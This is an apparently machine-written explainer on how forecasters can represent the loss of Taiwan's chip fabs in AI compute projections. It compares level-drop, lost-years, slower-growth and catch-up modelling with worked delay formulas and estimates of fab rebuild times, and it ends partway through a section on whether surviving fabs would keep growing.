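# How to represent the loss of chip factories in AI compute projections: level drop, lost years, slower growth or catch-up

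## How does a compute-based forecast turn chips into a date?

A compute-based forecast predicts when AI will reach a given level of ability, based on how much computing power, or compute, will be available to build and run it. The forecaster estimates how much compute that ability requires, projects how fast compute will grow, and finds the year when the projection reaches the requirement. Many forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, work this way.

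The projection assumes that chips keep arriving. A war over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, could cut off a large share of them, and the forecaster would then have to redraw the compute path. There are four simple ways to do this. In a level drop, compute falls once and then grows at its old percentage rate from the lower level. With lost years, the whole path shifts later by a fixed number of years. With slower growth, the percentage rate is lower after the shock, for a time or for good. With catch-up, compute grows faster after the shock until it is back near its old path.

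The forecast date depends heavily on how the loss of chip factories is represented. Suppose compute grows 2.2 times a year and some AI ability needs 100 times today's amount. If new factories bring compute back to within 1% of its old path by the original arrival date, the ability arrives about five days late. If the same factory loss permanently slows compute growth to 1.25 times a year, the ability arrives almost 15 years late.

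### From factory to stock

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. AI chips come from fabs that run a leading-edge process (the most advanced manufacturing technology in volume production at the time) or one close to it. Chip output is the computing capacity of the new AI chips made worldwide in a year. The compute stock is the combined capacity of all AI chips installed and working. A missile strike on a fab cuts chip output, but the chips already in data centres keep running.

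Because chips differ in computing power, forecasters count them in H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, converts each chip by its peak number of 8-bit operations per second. A Google TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

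Chips add to the compute in use only once they are installed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Losing a fab would therefore affect the stock of running chips only after some months, as the chips already in the pipeline run out.

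Output also equals spending times price-performance, which is the number of operations per second that one dollar of hardware buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, price-performance has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. The biggest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, a factor of 1.7. Multiplying the two factors gives about 2.5, which matches Epoch AI's measured yearly growth in the computing power of AI chips sold.

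The stock then follows from a piece of bookkeeping:

stock next year = stock this year + output during the year − chips retired during the year

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, gives yearly figures for the stock of AI compute and the output of new chips. It projects a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and an output of 60 million in 2027, for a total of 100 million. One year's production would therefore exceed the entire existing stock. This is normal when growth is this fast, and it's why a cut in output lowers the projected stock so soon, even though it destroys no working chips.

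There is less agreement on how much to subtract for retired chips. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses the same calculation in continuous time and subtracts chips at a rate of about 30% of the stock a year for breakdowns and obsolescence. Epoch AI's chip database leaves out retirement, on the grounds that older chips make up a small part of a fast-growing total.

That is a good reason to ignore retirement in normal times, but it depends on fast growth, which a factory loss takes away. If a stock of 100 chips would grow to 220 in a year with no retirement, output must be 120. Losing 60% of that output leaves 48 new chips, so the stock ends the year at 148. If 30 of the original chips retire, output must be 150 to reach the same 220, and losing 60% of it leaves the stock at only 130. Ignoring retirement therefore makes the shock look milder than it would be. The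 error is probably smaller than in this example, because part of the 30% is obsolescence, and owners who can't buy new chips have a strong incentive to keep the old ones running.

### From stock to date

Better software lets the same chips do more, so forecasters usually work in effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency. A milestone is the amount of physical or effective compute at which forecasters expect a given AI capability to arrive.

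If the stock grows by a factor g every year, then after t years it is g^t times its starting size. Suppose the milestone requires M times the starting size. Setting g^t equal to M and solving for t gives the date formula:

years to the milestone = log(M) / log(g)

The logarithms can use any base, as long as it is the same in the numerator and denominator. If compute grows 2.2 times a year, a milestone at 3 times today's compute is 1.4 years away and one at 100 times is 5.8 years away. The second milestone requires 33 times as much compute as the first but takes only about four times as long to reach. Forecasters can therefore be badly wrong about how much compute a capability needs and still be wrong about its date by only a few years. Errors in the growth rate matter more, because the whole result is divided by log(g).

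The formula works only if the growth rate is constant. When the rate changes, the forecaster calculates each period separately. Two years of growth at 2.2 times a year multiply the stock by 4.84, so it must still grow by a factor of 20.7 to reach the hundredfold milestone. If growth then falls to 1.5 times a year, that takes another 7.5 years, for a total of 9.5.

### What the models keep track of

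A forecaster can only enter a shock into a quantity that the model contains, and the main models contain rather different things.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Cotra then projected how much the largest training run would cost, how much computation a dollar would buy and how much software would improve. The median forecast was 2050. Tom Davidson's later takeoff model set the compute requirement in the same way and added a feedback loop in which AI automates more and more of the research that produces better AI. Both models calculate compute from spending and price-performance and don't track the number of installed chips. A forecaster who wants to remove some fabs from such a model therefore has to express the loss as more expensive compute or lower spending.

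With Davidson's settings, the takeoff model put artificial general intelligence at 2040. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that newer data bring that date forward to the late 2020s or early 2030s, because compute and algorithms both improved faster than the model assumed.

GATE is the most useful of these models here because it tracks stock and output separately. Destroying data centres would lower the stock, while losing fabs would lower what each year adds to it. GATE also distinguishes better hardware, which arrives only with new chips, from better software, which improves every chip already installed, and this difference matters after a shock. The cost of adding compute in GATE rises more than proportionally with the speed of expansion relative to the existing stock, so a quick catch-up is possible but expensive.

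The model has no variable for the number of fabs standing, though, because fabs are just one of the things that investment buys. The forecaster would have to cap output or raise the cost of expansion by hand. GATE's standard version also has a planner with perfect foresight, who would stock up on chips before the war. The obvious remedy for that is to restart the simulation on the day of the shock.

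The AI Futures Project's own model instead sets its milestones in effective compute by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. It allows for compute growth to slow as chip production, investment or energy run short. Its input is a path for the compute of a leading AI project. The model doesn't include chip factories, so the forecaster has to estimate the effect of losing them separately and then enter a lower path. That path can take any of the four shapes, and the model provides no basis for choosing among them.

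*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses only the growth rate of a company's total research compute as its compute input. Research compute covers training and experiments but not serving customers. A forecaster can represent slower growth by lowering that rate. To represent a one-time drop, the forecaster would first have to add a level of compute to the model.

A plain spreadsheet like Dean's is useful for representing the loss of chip factories. It includes both output and stock, and it splits growth in output into better chips (1.35 times a year) and more chips (1.65 times a year). A lost fab belongs in the second factor. However, the spreadsheet doesn't model how prices or investment would respond.

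### How fast is the stock growing?

The newest long-range projection is the *Compute Forecast* from Europe 2031, a scenario project about Europe's position in AI. In this forecast, compute growth slows from 3.4 times a year historically to about 2.2 times today and 1.25 times by 2031, mainly because the world can't build enough of the lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips.

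These figures appear to be gigawatts of data-centre power. The forecast starts from 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 and ends at about 370. If the annual growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.25 in equal proportional steps over five years, power rises 12.5 times, to 375 gigawatts, which is close to the forecast's final figure.

Growth in power understates growth in compute, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. OpenAI tripled its data-centre power in 2024 and again in 2025, while its compute grew about fourfold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. At that ratio, 2.2-fold growth in power means about 2.9-fold growth in operations per second, which is close to Epoch AI's finding that the world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. The historical figure of 3.4 becomes 4.5 when converted the same way, but Epoch AI measured growth of only about 3.3 times a year from 2022 to the start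 of 2026. The 3.4 may therefore already have been a figure for operations, not power.

The evidence for 2026 suggests somewhat slower growth. Epoch AI found in October that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. On November 18, Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* that compute capacity grew 2.6 times in a year.

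The bookkeeping rule converts sales, which are output, into a stock. If the total tripled to 20 million H100-equivalents during 2025, about 13 million were new that year. Sales 2.5 times as large in 2026 would add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, or 2.7 times the 2025 total. If sales kept growing at the same pace, the stock's annual growth factor would settle towards 2.5. So the stock, measured in operations per second, is now growing by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 2.7 a year.

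The fall to 1.25 is still a forecast, and measured in operations it would be about 1.7. Dean reached a similar number for output in a different way. He expected limits on wafers to slow growth in the number of chips to about 1.25 times a year after 2027, while each chip kept improving by 1.35 times a year, which together give about 1.7. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because Europe 2031 draws heavily on the same group's work.

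### The running example

The running example keeps all other assumptions fixed so that the four representations can be compared. The compute stock grows by a factor of 2.2 each year, and no chips retire. The shock removes 60% of the world's chip output but leaves all installed chips intact. The two milestones require 3 times and 100 times the compute available on the date of the shock, so without the shock they would be reached 1.4 and 5.8 years after that date.

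These numbers are illustrative. The growth rate is a little below what Epoch AI now measures. It is close to Dean's projection of 2.25 and to Epoch AI's figure of 2.3 times a year for growth in the total computing power of Nvidia's chips since 2019. At 2.6 times a year, the hundredfold milestone would be 4.8 years away instead of 5.8. The 60% is a round number for a shock that removes more than half of the world's output, not an estimate of Taiwan's share. The example assumes no software progress, so both milestones are amounts of physical compute.

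There are two milestones because the same shock can affect them very differently. The near one would arrive before the fabs were rebuilt. The far one leaves several years for rebuilding, or for the effects of slower growth to accumulate. All later calculations use these numbers.

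## How much chip output depends on Taiwan, and how long would replacing it take?

Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced logic chips that AI needs (the chips that do the calculating, rather than store data), according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. If all of that production stopped, the world would at first lose much more than the 60% of output in the running example. The length of the loss is less certain, with published estimates ranging from 20 months to 15 years. The estimates differ largely because they count different things. Companies can build and equip factories in a few years, but they might need much longer to relearn what Taiwan's engineers know.

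### How large is Taiwan's share?

People usually quote a slightly higher number, 92%. ITIF (2025), a US technology-policy think tank, puts Taiwan's share at 18% of the world's semiconductor production but 92% of the capacity for the most complex logic chips. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, the RAND Corporation's 2023 report on a policy exercise about Taiwan's chips, uses the same 92%, taken from BCG and SIA (2021), a joint study by the Boston Consulting Group and the US chip industry's trade association.

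*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) dates the number to 2019. At that time Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's leading-edge chips for the firms that design them, had no leading-edge fab outside Taiwan.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) puts TSMC's share of the market for the main processors in AI chips at around 90%. That figure covers the whole company, including whatever TSMC makes in Arizona, rather than Taiwan alone. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that Nvidia's annual report lists Samsung as well as TSMC as a foundry (a company that makes chips for others). China also has a small but growing supply chain of its own.

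Counting wafers understates the dependence on Taiwan, because making AI chips also requires advanced packaging, which means cutting up the wafer and mounting each processor next to its memory. TSMC runs 11 advanced packaging plants in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*, and its Arizona packaging plants are still only planned. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that in early 2026 TSMC was sending its Arizona chips back to Taiwan for packaging and testing. If Taiwan were cut off now, Arizona would keep making wafers but would have trouble turning them into AI chips. Intel is the most likely fallback, because advanced packaging is already the main thing outside customers buy from it.

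The war might also spread. An analyst cited by Tom's Hardware argues that an invasion of Taiwan would shut down South Korea's chipmakers too. That would remove Samsung's fabs and also reduce the supply of memory, because two of the three big memory suppliers, Samsung and SK hynix, are Korean.

### What could other fabs make?

TSMC's first Arizona fab makes chips on N4, which is one generation behind N3 and two behind N2, TSMC's newest process in volume production. Tom's Hardware reports that the fab's capacity is growing 1.8-fold in 2026. The second fab should start N3 production in the third quarter of 2027. TSMC is building the shells of the third and fourth fabs, and expects the third to make N2 chips later this decade.

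In July 2026 TSMC added $100 billion to the $165 billion it had already committed. Fortune (2026) reports that the extra money will probably pay for four more fabs on top of the six already planned, but doesn't give dates for the additional four.

Taiwan's capacity is growing too. Tom's Hardware estimates that TSMC will reach about 90,000 N2 wafers a month by the end of 2026, all of them in Taiwan. TSMC intends to raise that capacity by 70% a year through 2028, which would bring it to about 260,000 a month when Arizona may only just be starting on N2. Before the July expansion, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that Arizona will hold around 30% of the company's capacity for N2 and better once the site is complete, according to Wccftech. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2025) gives a similar figure for the United States as a whole, nearly 30% of the most sophisticated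 chips by 2032, if companies build everything they have announced. The Trump administration wants domestic fabs to meet 40% of US demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, but Taiwan's government has called a shift of 40% "impossible".

TSMC's other foreign sites matter less for now. Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025) reports that TSMC will use a new Japanese plant for more advanced chips than it first planned, possibly as advanced as N3. However, Tom's Hardware lists construction there as stalled. The German fab will make only older types of chip.

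Samsung and Intel are the alternatives to TSMC. Zuhair reports that Meta, Qualcomm and AMD are looking at Samsung for future products because TSMC is short of capacity. Intel has one large new fab, which should reach about 40,000 wafers a month when fully ramped, but its leading-edge business is still tiny next to TSMC's. According to an estimate in Tom's Hardware, Intel earned at most $3.6 billion in 2025 from processes that use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns, compared with about $62 billion for TSMC. Both rivals' processes are also somewhat worse than TSMC's, which lowers the computing power of their chips.

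Neither company could quickly take over Nvidia's orders. Engineers design a chip for a particular process, and adapting it to another takes years, according to Stratechery. Surviving fabs could prioritize AI chips over phone and laptop chips, but only AI chips already designed for their processes.

The right share for Taiwan depends on when the shock comes. If TSMC keeps 90% of the market for AI processors and 70% of its newest capacity stays in Taiwan, Taiwan's share will be 63%. The 60% in the running example therefore suits a war in the early 2030s, after a successful build-out in Arizona, better than a war in 2027.

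### What would stop, and what would need rebuilding?

A blockade could stop all of Taiwan's chip output without damaging any fabs. In one scenario of the RAND exercise, China inspects all cargo entering and leaving the island and forbids sales of high-end chips to the United States. Taiwan responds by halting those exports to everyone. China then blocks nearly all fuel imports, large factories shut down, and Taiwan's chip output falls to zero.

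China could reverse that loss by letting the fuel back in, and nothing would have to be rebuilt. But a leading-edge wafer goes through some 5,000 steps, so the restarted fabs would produce their first new chips months after the power returned. Wafers that were partly processed when the power failed would probably be scrap. BCG and SIA note that several Japanese fabs stayed shut for several months after the 2011 earthquake. A six-month blockade would probably eliminate between seven and twelve months of output.

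China might also take over the fabs in working order. In RAND's other scenario, Taiwan accepts unification peacefully and production continues under Chinese control, although skilled workers start to leave and Western partners withdraw their technology. *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China* (Franklin, 2024) summarises a paper by Gabriel Collins and Andrew Erickson, who argue that China could gain a near-monopoly this way. The world's chip output might hardly fall at first, but an American AI company could still lose most of its supply. A forecaster therefore has to decide whose compute the projection covers before including this case.

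Damage to the machines would last longer than a blockade. Yadav and Reason, writing for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, think Taiwan is more likely to sabotage its equipment than to blow up its fabs, since small changes to delicate parts can ruin production. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC's EUV machines have a remote self-destruct function. The buildings, power supply and staff might survive, but the owners would have to install new machines and prove that they work.

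Getting those machines could be slow. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and Yadav and Reason estimate that TSMC has half of all ASML's machines. If TSMC lost most of them, ASML would have to replace a large share of the machines it has installed worldwide while also supplying Samsung and Intel. This case also assumes that China does not control Taiwan. If it did, Western suppliers would probably send nothing to the island, and everyone else would have to build new fabs elsewhere.

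The worst case is losing both the fabs and the engineers. Other countries would then need new buildings, machines and workers, and they would have to work out for themselves much of what TSMC's staff know from experience. Yadav and Reason doubt that an evacuation would solve this, because someone would have to identify the irreplaceable people in advance and get them off the island during an invasion. Some of the know-how would survive because TSMC already has experienced people in Arizona. TweakTown's *Taiwan is king* describes employees settling in Phoenix with their families.

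### How long does a new fab take?

A fab goes through four stages. Builders put up the shell and the cleanroom, and then technicians install the machines, which the industry calls tools. In qualification, engineers run test wafers until the chips meet the customer's requirements. Finally, the fab raises its volume and its yield, which is the share of chips on each wafer that work.

BCG and SIA estimated that a fab typically takes two to four years to build and bring into commercial production, and needs 3,000 to 6,000 staff. Wei estimated two to three years when he explained TSMC's 2026 budget. He expected that year's spending to add almost nothing to supply in 2026, a little in 2027, and significantly more only in 2028 and 2029. Spending on replacement fabs right after a war would take just as long to add supply.

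TSMC's first Arizona fab took longer than either range:

- **2020:** TSMC announces the project, as Michigan Public (2025) recounts.
- **December 2022:** TSMC celebrates the arrival of the first tools with a "tool-in" ceremony, which Schell, Diamond and Ellis describe.
- **July 2023:** TSMC says it can't find enough skilled workers and delays mass production to 2025, according to Fortune (2023).
- **Late 2024:** The fab ramps up to high-volume production, slightly ahead of the revised date.
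- **2026:** Capacity is still growing, by a factor of 1.8 during the year.

The first tools arrived two to three years after the announcement, and volume production began about two years later, for a total of four to five years. The growth in 2026 shows that the fab was well short of its eventual output when volume production began, so filling it took about six years.

A fab built after a war might take less time than this, because some of the delay came from problems that a second attempt can avoid. TSMC was building in a new country, with untrained workers who clashed with its managers. The second Arizona fab is going better. TSMC was installing its tools in 2026 and expects production in the third quarter of 2027. A government that treated chips as a wartime emergency could also speed up permits and pay for night shifts.

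On the other hand, the Arizona fab had help from TSMC's operations in Taiwan. TSMC required engineers to train there for as long as 18 months, and it could copy a process that already worked and send over the people who had made it work. After the loss of Taiwan, a new fab would have much less of that help, and dozens of projects would compete for the same tools and technicians.

Replacing Taiwan also means building many fabs. The site list in Tom's Hardware implies that Taiwan will have 13 fab phases (separate production units, each about what the press calls a fab) on N5 or newer processes by the end of 2026. TSMC used to build or convert about four phases a year worldwide, but has managed nine a year in 2025 and 2026. Once the first phase is ready, completing 13 would take about a year and a half at nine a year, or just over three years at four a year. With Wei's two to three years for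 the first, the total is roughly three and a half to six years.

That calculation is optimistic, because the nine include conversions of existing fabs and TSMC is achieving this pace with its Taiwanese organisation intact. It is also slightly too pessimistic, because three of the Arizona phases are already on the way.

### Why do published estimates differ so much?

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the shortest estimate. It cites a report that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, but doesn't explain how the report reached this number. As described, the 20 months is the time needed to close a gap in technology, not to replace the lost output. Even if Samsung matched TSMC's best process by then, it would still have only its own fabs, and in RAND's figures from 2021 Samsung had 17% of the foundry market against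 TSMC's 54%.

BCG and SIA considered a permanent loss of all Taiwanese foundries and concluded that the rest of the world would need at least three years and $350 billion to build equivalent capacity. The Taipei Times (2021) left out the "at least" and reported that replacement would take three years, which turns a minimum into an estimate. BCG and SIA treat replacement as a matter of construction and investment. They mention that new fabs must recruit and train thousands of people, but add no extra time for learning to run TSMC's processes without TSMC.

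The cost has also risen since 2021. TSMC's Arizona plan comes to $265 billion for ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, or about $22 billion per plant. At that price, replacing the 13 newest phases in Taiwan would cost almost $290 billion, not counting the packaging plants or the older fabs. Spending even $350 billion over three years would mean about $117 billion a year, nearly double TSMC's 2026 budget of $60–64 billion.

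The longest estimates come from a 2022 discussion among chip-policy specialists, which the LessWrong post also cites. Its introduction predicted that world production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. One participant said that without Taiwan's engineers the industry would be at least a decade behind. The reasoning was that a company might finish a fab in three years and still fail to run it at capacity, because TSMC's high yields depend on secret knowledge that its staff carry in their heads. Suppliers' engineers, who work alongside TSMC's in Taiwan, would be missing too.

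This is a good argument for adding years to the BCG and SIA figure, but it doesn't support an estimate of 15 years at early-2000s output. ITIF puts 82% of the world's chip production outside Taiwan, and BCG and SIA put 60% of logic capacity outside it. Samsung and Intel both run EUV processes that didn't exist in the early 2000s. The discussion also took place before TSMC's Arizona fab reached volume production. That fab relied on Taiwanese help, but the rest of the world now has a working copy of a recent process and a workforce that can run it.

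| Estimate | What it measures | Buildings or know-how? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months, cited in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | Rivals catching up with TSMC's technology | Know-how |
| 2–3 years, from TSMC's chief executive | One new fab by an experienced company | Buildings and tools |
| At least 3 years and $350 billion, from BCG and SIA | Capacity equal to all Taiwanese foundries | Buildings and tools |
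| 4–5 years, from TSMC's record in Arizona | A first fab in a new country, up to volume production | Both, with Taiwan's help |
| At least 10 years, from the 2022 discussion | Recovering from the loss of Taiwan's engineers | Know-how |
| 15 years, from the same discussion | World output stuck at early-2000s levels | Both |

Other sources give no number. The US-Taiwan Business Council's *U.S., Taiwan, and Semiconductors* says replacing Taiwan-made chips would be nearly impossible even over several years, which is more consistent with the Arizona record than with the 20-month figure.

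### What range should a forecaster use?

If chip production in Taiwan stopped completely in the next year or two, a reasonable estimate of the loss is 85–95% of the world's AI chip output. The upper end applies if wafers made in Arizona could not be packaged anywhere, and a war that reached South Korea could push the loss higher. For a stoppage in the early 2030s, the range falls to about 60–70%, provided that TSMC finishes its Arizona plants roughly as planned.

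How long replacement takes depends on the kind of damage. Output counts as replaced here once yearly production, measured in computing capacity, returns to its level just before the shock, not to the level it would otherwise have reached by then. With a blockade, that takes as long as the blockade lasts plus one to six months. If the tools are ruined but the engineers are safe and suppliers can still reach Taiwan, two to four years seems right. Installation and ramp-up would take about two years, as in Arizona, and waiting for ASML's machines could add up to two more.

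If the fabs are destroyed and most of the engineers are lost, the estimated time to replace their output is about four to eight years. Four is possible because some fabs abroad are already under construction and better chip designs would get more computing out of each wafer. Eight allows for a queue for tools and several years of poor yields. The upper end is mostly a guess, since nobody has had to rebuild this much leading-edge production without the people who developed it.

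## What delay follows from a one-time drop in compute?

A one-time drop in compute delays a milestone by the time it takes to regrow the lost compute. In the running example, a 60% fall in the compute stock delays both milestones by 1.16 years, or about 14 months. Losing fabs differs slightly because it leaves the existing stock intact and reduces later additions. If the surviving fabs keep growing as before, losing 60% of output delays the near milestone by about 10½ months and the far one by almost 14.

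### The level-drop formula

Suppose the compute stock loses a share s on the day of the shock and then keeps growing by a factor g every year. After t years it is (1 − s) × g^t times its size before the shock. Setting this equal to the milestone M and solving for t gives:

years to the milestone = log(M) / log(g) + log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g)

The first term is the wait without any shock, so the second term is the delay:

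delay = log(1 / (1 − s)) / log(g)

A 60% loss leaves 40% of the compute stock, which has to grow 2.5-fold to return to its earlier level. At a growth rate of 2.2 times a year, this takes log(2.5) / log(2.2) = 1.16 years. The delay is the same however far away the milestone is.

The delay grows slowly with the size of the loss at first, then very quickly. Each halving of the remaining compute adds one doubling time to the delay, which is 10½ months if compute grows 2.2-fold a year. Going from a 90% loss to a 95% loss adds as much delay as going from no loss to a 50% loss. If the stock fell by 85–95%, the likely loss of output in a war in the next year or two, the delay would be 2.4 to 3.8 years.

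### Why the growth rate matters so much

The formula divides by log(g), so the same drop causes a much longer delay when compute grows slowly. A 60% loss causes a delay of nine months if compute grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, but more than four years if it grows by a factor of 1.25.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Delay from a 60% drop | Delay from a 90% drop | Wait for 100 times the compute, without a shock |
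|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 times | Historical rate in Europe 2031 | 9 months | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 2.5 times | Chip sales since 2024, from Epoch AI | 1.0 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 2.2 times | Running example | 1.16 years | 2.9 years | 5.8 years |
| 1.7 times | The 1.25 below, converted from power to operations | 1.7 years | 4.3 years | 8.7 years |
| 1.49 times | Flat spending, with price-performance improving at its recent pace | 2.3 years | 5.8 years | 11.5 years |
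| 1.25 times | Rate for 2031 in Europe 2031 | 4.1 years | 10.3 years | 20.6 years |

A level drop therefore causes a longer delay in models where spending has levelled off than in models where compute is growing fast. Once spending stops rising, only improvements in price-performance can make up the loss, so recovering from a 60% drop takes 2.3 years instead of about one.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a reason to expect spending to grow more slowly in future. It argues that investors would rather scale up in steps of about ten times, checking the returns after each step, than commit to a thousandfold increase at once. As projects take longer to build, each step takes longer too. A 60% loss sets compute back by about 40% of a tenfold step, which is a delay of about 14 months if a step takes three years and two years if it takes five. Europe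 2031 attributes its slowdown to lithography machines instead, but for a given growth rate the level-drop formula gives the same delay whatever the cause of the slowdown.

"Severe" here refers to the length of the delay in years. As a fraction of the original wait, the delay is the same at every growth rate. A 60% loss makes the wait for 100 times the compute about 20% longer in every row of the table. A forecaster who assumes slow growth adds four years to a date that was already 20 years away.

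The growth rate must also be that of the quantity the milestone refers to. Dean projects that the world's compute stock will grow 2.25 times a year through 2027 but that the leading AI company's compute will grow 3.4 times a year, because the company's share of the stock also rises by half each year. At these rates, a 60% drop delays the world by almost 14 months but the company by only nine. The company's shorter delay assumes that its share of the smaller stock keeps rising, which can't continue for long.

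The delay is the same for every milestone only if growth is constant. After a 60% drop, the new path is always 40% of the old one, so a milestone arrives when the old path would have reached 2.5 times that amount. The delay therefore depends on growth after the original arrival date, not on growth on the day of the shock. If the yearly growth factor falls from 2.2 to 1.25 in equal proportional steps over five years and then stays there, the drop delays the near milestone by 1.7 years and the far one by 4.1. A forecaster who expects a slowdown but uses today's growth rate will underestimate both delays.

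### Chips, fabs or both?

The formula assumes that the stock shrinks to 40% of its size and then grows by the usual percentage, which implies that yearly output also falls by 60%. In the running example, a stock of 100 would normally gain 120 in the first year. If it falls to 40 and then grows 2.2-fold, it gains only 48.

So the level drop describes a shock that destroys 60% of the installed chips and 60% of the fabs. A forecaster who writes "a one-time cut of 60%" might mean that, or might mean only the chips, or only the fabs. The bookkeeping rule from earlier (next year's stock is this year's stock plus output) gives a different path for each:

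| What falls by 60% | Stock just after | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Delay at 3 times | Delay at 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 220 | 484 | 1,065 | none | none |
| Chips and output (the level drop) | 40 | 88 | 194 | 426 | 1.16 years | 1.16 years |
| Installed chips only | 40 | 160 | 424 | 1,005 | 12 weeks | 3 days |
| Output only | 100 | 148 | 254 | 486 | 10½ months | 1.15 years |

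Suppose missiles or sabotage destroy 60% of the world's installed AI chips but leave the fabs running as planned. The stock then stays 60 units below its old path. It reaches the near milestone of 300 units when the old path would have reached 360, a delay of log(360/300) / log(2.2) = 0.23 years, or 12 weeks. It reaches the far milestone of 10,000 units when the old path would have reached 10,060, a delay of three days. In general, the delay is log(1 + s/M) / log(g), where s is the number of units lost, M is the milestone and g is the annual growth factor. The delay shrinks towards zero as the milestone gets larger.

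On this arithmetic, destroying every AI chip in the world would delay the near milestone by only 19 weeks. The real delay would surely be longer, since the new chips would need working data centres and the owners might not want to rebuild in a war. But it would still be fairly short, because new chips soon provide more computing power than old ones. Epoch AI finds that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of the computing power of all Nvidia AI chips about four years after their introduction.

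Now suppose that the shock spares every installed chip but permanently removes 60% of output, and that the surviving fabs grow at the old rate. To reach 300 units, the stock has to gain 200. Because only 40% of the planned output arrives, this takes until the old plan would have delivered 500 units and brought the stock to 600. Since 600 is twice 300, the near milestone arrives exactly one doubling time late, or 10½ months.

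The same steps work for the far milestone. The stock has to gain 9,900 units, which requires 24,750 units of planned output, so the old path would have stood at 24,850. It would have got there 7.0 years after the shock instead of the 5.8 it needed for 10,000, and the delay is 1.15 years. The general formula is:

delay = log((M − s) / (M × (1 − s))) / log(g)

As M grows, this delay approaches the level-drop delay of 1.16 years from below, because the surviving chips stay fixed at 100 units and make up a smaller share of the total.

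A fab loss therefore produces a gradual level drop. The stock falls to 67% of its old path after one year, 52% after two and 46% after three, and eventually settles at 40%. Its yearly growth falls to 1.48 times in the first year, then recovers to 1.7, 1.9 and 2.05 times in the next three. Someone with only the first two years of data might easily conclude that growth had slowed permanently, even though the surviving fabs were expanding as fast as before.

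### Which of these is a fab loss?

Losing fabs removes future output but no installed chips, so only the output-only case describes it directly. The level drop would be right if the war also destroyed data centres in the same proportion. The case where only installed chips are lost doesn't describe a loss of fabs, but a forecaster can model it by mistake by subtracting a fixed number of chips from the projection and leaving later output unchanged.

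The level drop is still a good approximation for distant milestones. It overstates the delay by about three days for a milestone that needs 100 times today's compute, and by about three and a half months for one that needs 3 times today's compute. It is badly wrong for a milestone that is almost within reach. If an AI capability needs 10% more compute than exists today, cutting output by 60% delays it by two months, but the level-drop formula gives 14 months.

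Chip retirement improves the approximation. If owners retire 30% of their chips a year, as GATE assumes, the surviving chips disappear sooner and the stock falls faster towards 40% of its old path. The delay at the near milestone then rises from 10½ months to a little over 12. It can't exceed 14 months as long as the surviving fabs keep growing at the old rate.

The same formula gives longer delays for a larger loss, but the pattern is similar. Losing 90% of output delays the near milestone by 2.5 years and the far one by 2.9 years.

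*Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, a LessWrong post that builds on the AI 2027 scenario, simulates a Taiwan war as a one-time drop in the supply of new chips. It assumes that an invasion cuts the flow of new chips to American AI companies by a factor of 12 to 18. Its code keeps the leading company's existing compute, divides the monthly additions by that factor, and then lets the additions grow at their old rate of about 3.4 times a year. By the formula above, dividing by 18 would eventually put the company 2.4 years behind its old path.

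The code also lets the company take over its rivals' compute on the day of the invasion, which multiplies both its stock and its new supply by 2.5. This shortens the 2.4-year delay by nine months. The takeover adds no chips to the world, so it belongs in a forecast of one company's compute but not of the global stock.

Effective compute has the same ambiguity, because a cut in chips might leave software progress alone or slow it as well.

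### Would the surviving fabs keep growing?

Both the level drop and the output-only case assume that whatever survives grows by the same percentage as before. There is a decent argument for this. The war would not reduce demand for AI chips, and the companies that make lithography machines are mostly outside Taiwan. If the surviving chipmakers had 40% of the industry's old capacity, they would need only 40% as many new machines to grow at the old rate, and some of the machines meant for Taiwan would be available to buy.

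Recent growth rates are also encouraging. If chips improve by 1.35 times a year, the 1.8-fold growth in capacity at TSMC's first Arizona fab means its output of computing power grows about 2.4-fold, faster than in the running example. Dean cites reports that memory makers expanded production lines for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to AI processors, by 2.5 times in 2024. A war confined to Taiwan would spare most of those lines.

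However, the Arizona fab can't keep up that pace once TSMC has filled the building. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* leaves open how fast American production would expand after a war and says somebody should model it.

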